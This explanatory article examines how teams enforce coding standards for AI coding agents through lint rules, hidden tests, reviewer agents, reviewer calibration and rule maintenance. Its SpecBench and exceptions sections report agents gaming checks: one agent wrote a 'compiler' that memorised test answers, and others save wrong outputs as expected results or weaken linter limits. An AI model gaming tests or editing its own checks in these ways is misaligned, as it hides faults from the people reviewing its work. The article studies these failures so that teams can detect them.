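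Test coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing, is another weak proxy. In Böckeler's application, one file had 100% of its statements covered, but mutation testing, which deliberately introduces small errors into the code, produced 13 errors that no test detected. A broad test of the whole application had run the code without checking what it produced. Mutation testing takes so much computing that she ran it only on request, and it can't show whether the tests expect the right behaviour. Matteo Vaccari warns, in an article that Martin Fowler introduces in *Recent Changes* (Fowler, 2026), that tests offer less assurance when agents write both the tests and the code. OpenAI's snapshot tests carry this risk, since an agent whose code displays a wrong price can save that price as the expected output.

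The best recent measurements of the problem also concern tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a specification and tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests combined the features but required nothing beyond the specification. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test did both in the same query.

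All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers had it search for solutions. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap in any run was 21 points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

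Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure while missing its aim. The term is too broad if it suggests cheating. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and returned memorised answers. But other programs had features that worked separately and didn't share information properly, which an honest but incomplete attempt could also produce. The gaps show how far visible tests can mislead a team, but not how often agents deliberately exploit the tests or how often they satisfy lint rules without meeting the rules' purpose. Comparable counts for lint rules are hard to find.

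A team can use the study's method by keeping some tests where the agent can't read them. The shop might show the agent separate tests for discounts, currencies and failed rate lookups, but hide a test that combines all three, in which a customer orders a discounted kettle in yen while the rate server is down. The team still needs hidden tests even if it tells the agent to keep working until the visible ones pass. In the study, longer searches didn't reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and for Codex the gap was largest under a method that always kept the version with the best visible score.

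Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes a check he built to slow agents down before their changes went live in his music app. The check approved all the paperwork but missed every real bug. It then blocked him from withdrawing a faulty release while every page was blank, so he had to restore the earlier version directly through his hosting service. Any check that can block a release should have an emergency override that a person controls.

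### Exceptions and workarounds

An agent can also make a warning disappear by suppressing it, raising a limit or editing the check. The programmer Dan Abramov points out that teams need suppressions for false alarms, special cases and the gradual introduction of new rules, so forbidding them all would be a mistake. He suggests a second lint rule that reports attempts to suppress the most important rules. The shop could use this to require an engineer's approval for every new `network-exception` comment. It should require the same approval for changes to the linter's own files, where an agent could otherwise raise the ten-second limit.

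An agent can decide for itself whether to follow less important rules, as long as it records its decision. Böckeler lets the agent suppress some warnings if it gives a reason, and she found these exceptions a good place to start her code reviews. She told the podcast SE Radio that she trusts an agent's judgement more on function length than on security. When the agent raises a limit instead of switching the rule off, the warning returns if the code gets worse. But ten increases of 10% would raise a 50-line limit to about 130 lines, so someone should occasionally compare the current limit with the original.

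A suppression can also hide a real fault. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type information to old JavaScript projects. When an agent can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it suppresses the error with a comment. The comment marks the error for human review if it looks like a bug, or gives a neutral explanation if the code is valid. The comment itself causes an error once the original problem is gone, so outdated suppressions don't pile up.

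### False alarms and limits that harm the design

Even accurate checks produce many false alarms when a team has enough of them. If each of 50 checks wrongly rejects 1% of sound changes, independently of the others, about 40% of sound changes will fail at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A human programmer soon learns to ignore such warnings. An agent is more likely to act on them, and Böckeler worries that too much feedback could send it into a spiral of needless refactoring. Each new set of rules she switched on flagged both real problems and irrelevant ones.

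A team can limit the damage by first trying each new rule on code that should pass, as it would with a mined rule. A rule that never flags anything may have stopped working. The quickest way to check is to violate the rule on purpose, for example by deleting a timeout and running the linter.

Some limits push agents towards worse designs. Böckeler's limits on the length of files and functions led to useful refactoring at first. But the agent kept splitting interface components until some passed eight or ten values down through a chain of others that mostly didn't need them. Lopopolo, by contrast, says his snapshot tests discourage such chains because self-contained components are easier to test. His checks also explicitly told the agent to avoid passing values down this way, whereas a limit on length alone leaves the agent to decide how to comply.

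When a limit keeps producing awkward code, the team should loosen or remove it. Lopopolo has come to a similar view of some tests. According to *Ryan Lopopolo*, a profile on the AI Engineer conference's website, he argues that tests tied closely to how code works internally can force programmers to divide it in unnecessary places. He recommends deleting such tests, as long as others still check what the program does.

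## Using a second model to review code against the standards

The online shop's lint rule accepts a payment with two retries because it checks the number but can't detect that the request charges a customer's card. A language model can often identify this from the surrounding code, so teams use reviewer agents for standards that take some judgement to apply.

### How a reviewer agent works

A reviewer agent usually starts when someone submits or updates a pull request. At a minimum, it gets the diff (the lines the change adds and removes) and instructions on what to look for. OpenAI's code reviewer can also search the whole repository and run the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than with the diff alone. However, *SWE-PRBench* (2026)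 found that whether more context helps a reviewer depends on how well it is selected.

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI uses several model reviewers, each of which checks code against the standards of one speciality. An attendee's notes on an April 2026 talk by Lopopolo list reliability, security, performance, frontend architecture, package layering and quality assurance. The team based the reviewers on patterns in hundreds of pull requests that people had reviewed. Each reviewer reads a few short documents, which the agents that write the code can also read. In the London talk that Tessl transcribed, Lopopolo described these documents as bulleted lists and the setup as an automated job that points models at a set of text files.

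The reviewers for security and reliability run every time an agent pushes new code. According to Lopopolo, they check, among other things, whether network code has timeouts and retries and whether a new interface is impossible to misuse. An engineer with a good sense of the product also wrote down what a plan for testing a feature should contain. A reviewer can now check each change that users will see against that description, including whether the author attached the right screenshots or video.

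The online shop's reliability reviewer might have these instructions:

```markdown
Read docs/RELIABILITY.md, the task, the diff and any code the diff calls.

For each network call that the change adds or alters, check:
- Could a very slow reply stall a customer's page?
- Could a retry repeat a payment or an order?
- If the call fails, could the customer see a guessed value?

Report a problem only if you can name the line, the rule it breaks
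and a way it could cause harm. Grade it:
P0: could charge customers wrongly or take the shop offline
P1: could stall or break a page that customers use
P2: breaks a written rule, but the harm would be small
Don't report anything less serious. If nothing is left, approve.
```

The questions cover what the lint rule can't check. Requiring each comment to cite a line, the rule it breaks and the harm it could cause makes the comments easy to verify and discourages remarks such as "consider improving the error handling".

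Each reviewer agent posts its comments in the pull request. The authoring agent reads them, changes the code and pushes a new version, and the reviewers run again. In his February article, Lopopolo says this loop continues until every reviewer agent is satisfied.

### When the author gives way to every comment

At first the loop often failed to finish. Lopopolo told Latent Space that his team had instructed the authoring agent to acknowledge and respond to every comment, and that it was "willing to be bullied" by the reviewer. The agent kept changing the code, and each new version drew new comments.

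Suppose six reviewers examine each version of a change, and each has a 30% chance of criticising acceptable code. All six will have no criticism only 12% of the time (0.7⁶), so an acceptable change will need 8.5 rounds on average to get past all of them. If each reviewer's chance falls to 5%, the average is 1.4 rounds. These figures assume that the reviewers' complaints are independent and that no revision makes the code worse.

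OpenAI changed the instructions for both the reviewers and the author. It told the reviewers to lean towards merging and to report only problems graded P2 or more serious, on a scale where P0 means that merging the change would be disastrous. It allowed the author to defer or reject comments. Lopopolo pointed out that human reviewers often suggest work that would double the size of a change, but intend it only for the list of future work. An agent that hasn't been told this will treat the suggestion as an order. According to the conference's summary of another talk by Lopopolo, requiring the author to address every comment also makes it focus on minor details.

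He hasn't published before-and-after figures, and both changes carry risks. A reviewer that leans towards merging will miss more problems, and an author allowed to reject comments could reject a correct one. The shop could reduce the second risk by requiring a written reason for each rejection and a person's approval before an agent overrides a P0. Deferred comments should go into a list that somebody reads.

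Trębacz and colleagues give a more general reason for restraint. They want a comment's expected benefit to exceed its expected cost, so a reviewer should try to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If checking a comment takes five minutes, a false alarm wastes another ten, and a correct warning saves an hour, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 22% chance of being right. A comment about a name that saves only four minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes five. When an agent reads the comments, checking takes nobody's time, but false alarms may still do damage because agents tend to edit even sound code under review.

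### Anthropic's criteria for good design

Reliability questions have fairly definite answers. In a 2026 account of building applications over many hours without human help, an engineer at Anthropic took on a harder quality, the visual design of web pages. Claude's designs were usable but bland, and when it graded its own work, it praised results that a person would have found mediocre. The engineer gave the grading to a separate agent, the evaluator, and replaced "is this design beautiful?" with four criteria:

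| Criterion | What the evaluator judged |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood |
| Originality | Whether there are deliberate choices, or only templates, defaults and clichés such as purple gradients over white cards |
| Craft | Whether spacing, contrast, colour harmony and the hierarchy of type are technically sound |
| Functionality | Whether users can see what the page is for and complete tasks without guessing |

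Design quality and originality carried more weight because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. The engineer gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores to bring its judgement closer to the engineer's and keep its scores from drifting. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, tried it out, scored it and wrote a critique for the agent that had made it. This took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

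The scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so the criteria hadn't fully captured the engineer's taste. The wording of the criteria also had side effects. For example, the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike. Even the first versions, made before the evaluator had commented, were better than pages made without the criteria, so some of the benefit came from writing the standard down and giving it to the model that made the pages.

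The engineer then used the same approach for whole applications. The evaluator clicked through the running program, graded its depth, functionality, appearance and code, and sent the work back if any score was below the minimum. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what would count as finished, such as 27 criteria for the level editor of a game-making program. The full system produced a program whose games worked, while a single agent given the same request produced one whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the full system also had a planning agent, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

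At first, the evaluator would find a real fault, conclude that it didn't matter and approve the work. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable, but making a separate evaluator more sceptical was still much easier than making a model critical of its own work.

When a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the code, the evaluator was a waste of money on tasks that model could already do reliably, but it remained useful on harder ones. In a music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. A team that changes models should therefore check whether each evaluator is still worth its cost.

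### Calibrating a reviewer against senior engineers

The Anthropic engineer could compare the evaluator's verdicts with one person's taste. A team needs to know how often its reviewer agrees with the senior engineers whose standards it is supposed to apply. Suppose the shop takes 100 past changes that played no part in writing the reviewer's instructions. The senior engineers settle on a verdict for each change without seeing the model's, and the model reviews the same changes:

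| | Engineers flag the change | Engineers accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the change | 24 | 10 |
| Model accepts it | 6 | 60 |

The model and the engineers agree on 84 of the 100 changes, so **agreement** is 84%. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because a reviewer that approved every change would agree with the engineers on 70.

**Kappa** corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. The engineers flag 30% of the changes and the model flags 34%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would flag 0.30 × 0.34 = 10.2% of the changes and both would accept 0.70 × 0.66 = 46.2%, for a chance agreement of 56.4%. Then

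κ = (0.84 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) ≈ 0.63

The model achieves 63% of the possible improvement over chance. The reviewer that approved everything would score zero.

**Recall** is the share of the engineers' objections that the model also raises, 24 of 30 or 80%. The lower it is, the more problems would be missed if nobody else reviewed the code. **Precision** is the share of the model's flags that the engineers agree with, 24 of 34 or 71%. The lower it is, the more often the reviewer would send back work that the engineers would have accepted, making the loop more likely to stall. Both figures are rough because there are so few cases, with 95% intervals of about 63% to 90% for recall and 54% to 83% for precision.

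Whether 0.63 is good enough depends on how well the engineers agree with one another. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) notes that even expert reviewers disagree about design and maintainability. If two of the shop's engineers, judging separately, reach a kappa of only 0.65, the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used this kind of comparison to assess 54 models as judges. The scores of 36 correlated strongly with people's, but only 27 of those also matched the level of agreement between people. Correlation can mislead because a judge that always scores two points too high correlates perfectly with a human and still passes work that the human would fail.

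Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025), a model and human judges agreed on 77.7% of refactorings, but kappa was only 0.047. Most of the refactorings were correct, and the model tended to accept the incorrect ones too. The shop's sample should therefore include many changes that the engineers rejected. But a high share of rejected changes makes precision look better than it will be in daily use. If only ten of every 100 ordinary changes deserve a flag and the model's error rates stay the same, it will flag eight of those ten and about 13 of the other 90, so precision will drop to 38%.

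The counts also don't show whether the model objected for the right reason. If the engineers flagged a missing timeout and the model flagged a function name in the same change, the table counts this as agreement. Someone should match the model's individual objections to the engineers'. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that model judges agreed with people better when they checked whether a review had caught each known problem (kappa 0.53 to 0.62) than when they gave the review an overall score out of ten (0.31 to 0.45). Specific questions will probably also work better than overall scores for judging code.

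For grades such as P0 to P2, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) uses a weighted kappa that penalises larger disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, confusing a P0 with a P2 counts four times as much as confusing it with a P1.

The most useful part of the exercise is reading the 16 disagreements. Some of the ten changes that only the model flagged may contain faults the engineers missed. The six that only the engineers flagged may reveal a standard missing from the reviewer's documents. After revising the instructions, the team should test them on new changes, because the revisions may work only for those 16 cases. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that models' verdicts on code are sensitive to which model is used and how the prompt is designed, so the team should test again after changing either.

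### How well models judge maintainability and design

Model reviewers do best when the requirement is explicit. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model judging whether programs violated explicit requirements matched the experts' majority verdict 85% of the time (kappa 0.71). The models that judged SWE-Shield's design constraints did about as well. Agreement varies more on broader qualities. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), models counted the problems in code along 18 dimensions of quality, and their counts correlated with two researchers' counts at 0.40 to 0.68, depending on the dimension.

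Models do much worse at predicting what developers will prefer without being given the criteria. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, asked 13 models which of two pieces of code a developer had chosen. The best were only 6 to 18 percentage points better than a coin toss, even after the researchers discarded cases where swapping the order of the two changed a model's answer. When judging code completions, models gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to its clarity. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on information the model doesn't have, such as a team's conventions. People also found the task difficult. In small samples, a majority of annotators agreed with the developer between 67% and 83% of the time.

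*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports the worst result, but it tested reviews of agents' instruction files rather than code. Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code reviewed 446 pull requests that changed such files. The three recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns in the benchmark, although they had the full repository. They mainly missed questions of judgement, such as whether a rule was necessary or still true. The products ran their standard reviews, without criteria written for instruction files, and a reviewer tuned to report only serious bugs would be unlikely to flag a needless rule. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well a reviewer given a team's own standards would review code.

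Another way to judge a reviewing model is by how often developers act on its suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that agents made and 56.5% of those that people made, though a bot is easier to ignore than a colleague. The agents' adopted suggestions also increased the code's size and complexity more than people's did, which is a bad sign for maintainability, although some of the extra code may have been necessary. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 16.6%, because it counts comments rather than proposed code, but OpenAI had also trained its reviewer to make fewer and better comments.

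### Bias towards a model's own code

When one model both writes and reviews code, how much it favours its own work seems to depend mostly on how the team sets up the review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their own patches. In 99% of comparisons made in a new conversation, a patch that passed its tests scored higher than one that failed. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the response after writing it, and to 89% when it did both in the same response. In another experiment, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when they reviewed it in the conversation that produced it. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it. The remedy is to start every review in a new session that contains the code but not the conversation that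 produced it.

Even in a new session, a model may prefer code that resembles its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) concludes that this preference is real but small and mostly a matter of style, though most of the studies it draws on were not about code. In one of those studies, judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested the preference on short programs. Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other judges chose Claude's 63% and 64% of the time. That difference disappeared once the researchers removed comments and other surface features. DeepSeek preferred the other model's code in every pairing.

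*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found no sign that AI reviewers comment less on their own product's work. For three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code, reviewers made 58% to 65% more comments on those written by the same product, though a few heavily reviewed pull requests accounted for most of the difference. These counts don't measure the quality of the comments, and the pull requests may have differed. The OpenAI data from Trębacz and colleagues are a little less reassuring, because their reviewer missed known problems more often in Codex's code than in people's when it had less time to think.

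*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures a judge's bias towards its own model's work by comparing its scores with trusted verdicts, so that higher scores for better work aren't mistaken for favouritism. A team could test its own reviewer in the same way. Its engineers would judge 50 changes by each of two models, including the reviewer's own, then check whether the reviewer wrongly approves more of its own model's changes. Using a different model as reviewer may help, but it won't supply a standard that neither model has been told.

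### What still needs a human reviewer

The main argument for relying on model reviewers is the volume of code. Tessl reports that output on Lopopolo's team reached 70 pull requests per engineer per week. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take every engineer 17.5 hours a week. A model is also as likely to apply the timeout rule to the fortieth change of the day as to the first. Many projects already leave review to agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in a set of popular repositories, agents were the only visible reviewers of 59% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review.

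A reviewer agent can enforce only what it has been told or learned in training. If the team has never written down that customers mustn't see a guessed exchange rate, the agent that wrote the code and the agent reviewing it may both treat returning a default rate of 1 as a sensible precaution. Human review is one of the main ways a team discovers such gaps. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95% of agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked why the author had chosen a design and explained how the project worked. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also found that human and agent reviewers often focus on different aspects of a change.

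It makes sense for agents to review every change against the written standards, and for people to review new designs, changes that could do serious harm and a random sample of the rest. Lopopolo's team does most of its human review after merging, and he uses a sample of the code to work out where the agents are struggling. The sample can be small. In the calibration example, the engineers would have flagged 6 of the 66 changes that the model accepted. At that rate, an engineer who reads 20 accepted changes has an 85% chance of finding at least one that should have been flagged.

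People should also review every change to the standards. Yang and colleagues found that 72% of pull requests that changed instruction files received no substantive review of those changes. If someone mistypes the shop's limit as 100 seconds instead of 10, the agent writing the code will follow the wrong rule, and a reviewer agent that reads the same document will approve the result.

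## Keeping the standards up to date from corrections and failures

Written standards go out of date, and new kinds of task expose standards that nobody thought to record. Correcting one of an agent's pull requests doesn't improve the next one, so the team has to keep track of the corrections itself.

### A routine for corrections

Suppose agents at the online shop keep showing yen prices with two decimal places, although the yen has no smaller unit in use. Reviewers correct this about six times a week, and each correction takes ten minutes. The team could deal with it as follows:

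1. Record each correction when it happens, with a link to the code and a sentence about what was wrong. Problems from outside code review belong in the record too. In the London talk that Tessl transcribed, Lopopolo lists interrupted sessions, failed builds and errors in production.
2. Once a week, group the corrections that concern the same problem. "Yen has no cents", "use `format_price`" and "the Japanese page looks odd" may all describe one mistake. A mistake that has happened only once can usually wait, unless it could do serious harm.
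3. Find the cause, using the checks described earlier. *Build a self-improving AI coding practice* (2025) points out that the agent may lack a tool or permission, or that the code may be at fault. Perhaps `format_price` is in a package that page-drawing code isn't allowed to import. In that case the team should move the function, because a new rule would demand something the agent can't do.
4. Choose the weakest remedy that works. The team might first repair the old code that agents are copying, then move from written instructions towards a lint rule, as Lopopolo does. If the mistake could cost a lot of money, it can start with the lint rule.
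5. Try the remedy on past cases, including code that the team was right to accept. A rule against decimals in prices would fix the yen and spoil the euros. Keep these cases with the rule, so that another engineer can judge where it applies.
6. Give the rule an owner, who decides on exceptions and updates it when the code changes.
7. Set a date to review the rule, and delete it if it no longer does anything useful.

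Software can do much of this work. *Closing the Loop* (Sechdeva) describes how Salesforce automated it for a skill that writes other skills. Contributors kept receiving the same twelve review comments about structure. A weekly job now collects such comments, but only once people have merged at least 15 pull requests with new skills, so that it doesn't learn one reviewer's personal style. A model groups the comments, ranks the groups by frequency and severity, and checks whether a rule already covers each one. An editing agent then makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines. If the new version does worse on any test, the job stops. Otherwise it opens a draft pull request for a person to review.

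In its first six cycles, the job changed the instructions only twice, and the later changes were minor edits to reference files. Sechdeva takes this as evidence that the skill had come to include the reviewers' standards. That is plausible, but reviewers also leave fewer comments when they are tired of repeating themselves. Occasionally having someone review a few new skills in full would help show which explanation is right.

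### OpenAI's clean-up and Garg's flywheel

Lopopolo's team first cleaned up the code by hand on Fridays. This took a fifth of the working week, and Lopopolo reports that they couldn't keep up as output grew. The team then wrote down what it calls "golden principles", such as using shared packages instead of new helper functions. Background agents regularly scan the code for departures from these principles, update the quality grades and open small pull requests with fixes. An engineer can review most of these pull requests in under a minute. According to Tessl, the next scan uses the engineer's thumbs up or down, comparing it with the session logs.

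Lopopolo likens technical debt to a high-interest loan that is cheaper to pay off in small instalments. The comparison suits agents particularly well because they copy existing code. If a clumsy function stays in the code for a week, agents can write twenty more like it.

The team also has quick ways to add standards. When engineers work out in a chat thread how to prevent a problem, they tag the agent there, and it opens a pull request that adds their conclusion to the team's written guardrails. In the London talk, Lopopolo described a further effort to have agents study the team's corrections, failed builds and production errors every night to find missing guardrails and ways people could write better prompts.

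He regards all these events as signs, in some sense, that the agent lacked context. But Tang and colleagues found in their study of developers' sessions that the agent had often already received the instruction it broke. If a nightly job treats such failures as missing context, it will add another rule that the agent may also break. The job needs to be able to report that the rule already exists, so that the team can consider adding a check.

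In *Patterns for Reducing Friction in AI-Assisted Development*, Garg (2026) outlines a method that relies more on people, which he calls the feedback flywheel. He compares it to a retrospective, a regular meeting where a team discusses how its work has gone. daily.dev's *Feedback flywheel*, a summary of his April 2026 article on the method, lists four types of signal: context, instruction, workflow and failure. Each leads to a change in something the team shares, such as the background documents it gives agents, its stored commands or its playbook. The team looks for signals after each session, at stand-up meetings, at retrospectives and in a periodic review. Garg also wants teams to save prompts that worked especially well, which a log of corrections would miss.

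Meetings let people settle what a rule is for while they are agreeing on it. They suit a team whose agents produce a few changes a day, but not one that merges 70 pull requests per engineer per week. Garg describes the benefits he expects as hypotheses, and Lopopolo hasn't published figures on how often mistakes recur, so a team has to choose between their approaches based on its own circumstances. Garg has since released Lattice, an open-source framework. According to Fowler (2026) in *Fragments*, it includes a project folder where standards accumulate.

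### Ripple-down rules

Expert systems are programs that apply rules obtained from specialists, and their builders had to maintain growing collections of rules long before coding agents existed. One, Garvan ES1, added comments to patients' biochemistry reports to help general practitioners interpret them. It was in routine use from 1984, but its maintainers found it frustrating to update because a new rule could interfere with old ones. Paul Compton and R. Jansen developed ripple-down rules in response.

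UNSW's annotated reading list *Ripple Down Rules* summarises Compton and Jansen's 1990 paper. They argued that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion but can justify it, and that the justification is specific to a particular context. They concluded that people should collect expert knowledge one case at a time.

*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes the simplest version of the method. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert supplies the right conclusion and picks a feature that distinguishes this case from the one that prompted the rule that caused the error. The conclusion and feature form a new rule, which the system attaches as an exception to the old one. The system also stores the new case with the new rule as its "cornerstone case". In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule.

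The shop's timeout standard might grow like this:

| Rule | Condition | Verdict | Place in the tree | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code calls another server | Timeout of at most 10 seconds | Top | The exchange-rate call |
| 2 | The connection is meant to stay open | No timeout | Exception to rule 1 | The order listener |
| 3 | A customer's page can't appear until data arrives | Timeout of at most 10 seconds | Exception to rule 2 | The live parcel tracker |

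The system tests rule 1 first. It tests rule 2 only if rule 1 applies, and rule 3 only if rule 2 applies. The last rule that applies gives the verdict. The exchange-rate call meets the condition of rule 1 but not of rule 2, so it needs a timeout. The order listener also meets the condition of rule 2, but no customer is waiting for it, so it can stay silent for hours. The parcel tracker meets all three conditions, so it needs a timeout.

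Suppose four of the shop's 100 network calls keep a connection open. Rule 3 can change the verdict on at most those four, because the system never tests it on the other 96. If the engineer had rewritten rule 1 to handle the parcel tracker, she would have had to recheck all 100. Rule 3 also leaves the verdict on the order listener unchanged, because she had to choose a condition that the tracker meets and the listener doesn't.

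That leaves two long-lived connections with no stored case. If rule 3's condition is too broad, they could get the wrong verdict without anyone noticing. The method therefore limits the damage a correction can do but doesn't rule it out. Compton and Jansen treated the cornerstone cases as the most important resource for maintaining the system and rechecked all of them after every change.

The method did well in medical laboratories. By the time of the review, a commercial version called Labwizard had processed about 30 million patient reports. Adding a rule took an expert about a minute, even in systems with thousands of rules. Richards also cites studies in which experts usually reached a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases.

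A team that works with coding agents can copy much of this by storing a case with each rule, writing exceptions directly under the rule they limit, and rechecking old cases after a change. But it can't copy the guarantee, because an expert system tests conditions exactly and in a fixed order, whereas a language model reads the whole instruction file and may apply the listener's exception to a payment. A new line about parcel tracking could also affect how the agent writes unrelated code. A lint rule with exceptions arranged in a tree would keep the guarantee, but only if a program can test the conditions, and it may be hard to test whether a customer's page is waiting.

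The cases differ too. The expert system receives a laboratory report as a list of named values and responds with one of its prepared comments. A coding agent receives a task and a repository, and writes a program that may break several standards at once. The repository also keeps changing, so the verdict on an old case may no longer be right. When a new rule fails on an old case, someone has to decide whether the rule or the old verdict is wrong.

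### PRAXIS: learning from practice

Ripple-down rules need an expert for every correction. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to do without one by having an agent practise on a project's existing code. In their example of what such an agent has to learn, an agent's function for setting up a document-search engine ran without errors but failed every test. One reason was that the function didn't register its language model with a router that other parts of the program shared, so those parts silently used a default model.

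Access to the code was not enough to prevent such mistakes. When the researchers gave an agent the source code of everything the new functions depended on, its success rate rose only from 19% to about 23%. PRAXIS takes a different approach:

1. It selects functions that contain business rules or have many connections to others. It deletes the body of each function, and the agent rewrites it from a description.
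2. It runs the original and the rewritten function on the same inputs. The agent sees where the results differ and has up to three rounds to correct its version. If it still fails, it can look at the original.
3. The agent turns what it learned from the differences into short notes. Each note states a convention, when it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score from 0 to 1.
4. PRAXIS attaches each note to the function it came from and copies it to connected functions if a model judges it relevant there. It merges duplicates, and a model settles contradictions.
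5. When an agent later searches for, opens or edits one of these functions, PRAXIS adds the notes with a confidence of at least 0.7 to what the agent sees.

The last step matters because an agent that doesn't know a convention exists won't look it up. In the router example, nothing in the agent's reasoning suggested it thought anything was missing.

On KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from specialised projects, PRAXIS raised the success rate of the same agent and model from 19.1% (25 of 131 tasks) to 32.1% (42 tasks). The best competing agent solved 36 tasks (27.5%), six fewer than PRAXIS. When the researchers replaced practice with notes taken directly from the source code, the rate fell to 27.5%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. The benefit ranged from 1.5 percentage points with Qwen3.6-Plus to 26.7 with GPT-5.5.

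A competing method called SWE-Exp, which stores lessons from earlier tasks, solved only 7.8%, less than the 10.7% the underlying model solved without an agent. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to lessons that were too general and had not been screened for quality. A team that adds every correction to its instruction file risks the same result.

PRAXIS screens its notes, but its confidence scores may be unreliable. If two notes with a confidence of 0.7 make the same point, the merged note gets 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. That would be right if the two were independent, but one model wrote both and may have made the same error twice. PRAXIS can also update the scores as agents do real work. If an agent receives a note and then fails its task, PRAXIS multiplies the note's confidence by 0.8. A single failure therefore removes any note that scored below 0.875, even if the note had nothing to do with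 the failure.

A more basic limit is that PRAXIS treats the existing code as correct, so it can learn only what a project already does, even where its engineers wish it did something else. It also detects only differences in results. If the agent rewrote an exchange-rate function and left out the timeout, the new version would return the same numbers as the original, and the agent would learn nothing about timeouts. PRAXIS can recover only knowledge that has left traces in the code, although the paper describes its subject as knowledge that exists only in developers' minds.

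A team can use this delivery method without adopting the rest of the system. For example, any agent that opens the router's file will see a comment next to the router such as "register every model here, or later stages will use the default."

### Testing whether a new rule works

A rule can fix the mistake that prompted it and cause another elsewhere. An overall benchmark score is little help in spotting the new mistake, because it doesn't show which behaviour changed. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, recommend adding behavioural evaluations, which are small tests of whether an agent does a particular thing. In their example, someone asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, and the test fails if the agent answers without searching the web.

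The two Google engineers suggest starting with a test for one recent mistake. If there is only one good way to do the task, the test can require a specific action. If there are several, it should check the outcome, perhaps with a second model, so that an unexpected but sound solution still passes. The team should run the tests in batches and follow the pass rates over time, because agents' behaviour varies from run to run. An agent that passes each of 20 independent tests 90% of the time will pass all 20 in only 12% of runs, so a team shouldn't block a change over one failed test.

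The shop could test its new rule, "Show yen amounts without decimals", on three tasks. The results might look like this:

| Task | Right result | Passes without the rule | Passes with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a kettle's price in yen | No decimals | 6 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Show the same price in euros | Two decimals | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Export yen payments to the accounting system, which requires two decimals | Two decimals | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

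The rule works on the pages that prompted it, and the single failure with euros could easily be chance. But the rule has broken the export to the accounting system. The team should limit the rule to prices that customers see and run all three tasks again.

Salesforce tests for the same problem when its generator writes a new skill. The evaluation includes ten requests that should activate the skill and ten that shouldn't, with more than 80 other skills loaded. A skill that works well alone may never activate alongside others, or may respond to requests meant for another skill.

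A team with enough tests can let a model rewrite its own instructions. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which the model revises them until a failing test passes, while the other tests check for new faults. jedi.be's *Context flywheel* warns that without guardrails this is "just automated drift". Even with guardrails, the model may find wording that passes the test but helps with little else, so the team should keep some tasks out of the loop and try the final version on those.

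### When a rule pays for itself

The shop's six weekly corrections of yen prices take an hour of reviewers' time. Suppose that the team spends three hours finding the cause, writing the rule and testing it, and that the corrections then fall to one a week. That saves 50 minutes a week, less ten minutes of weekly upkeep. The time it takes to recover the three hours is

180 minutes / (50 − 10 minutes per week) = 4.5 weeks

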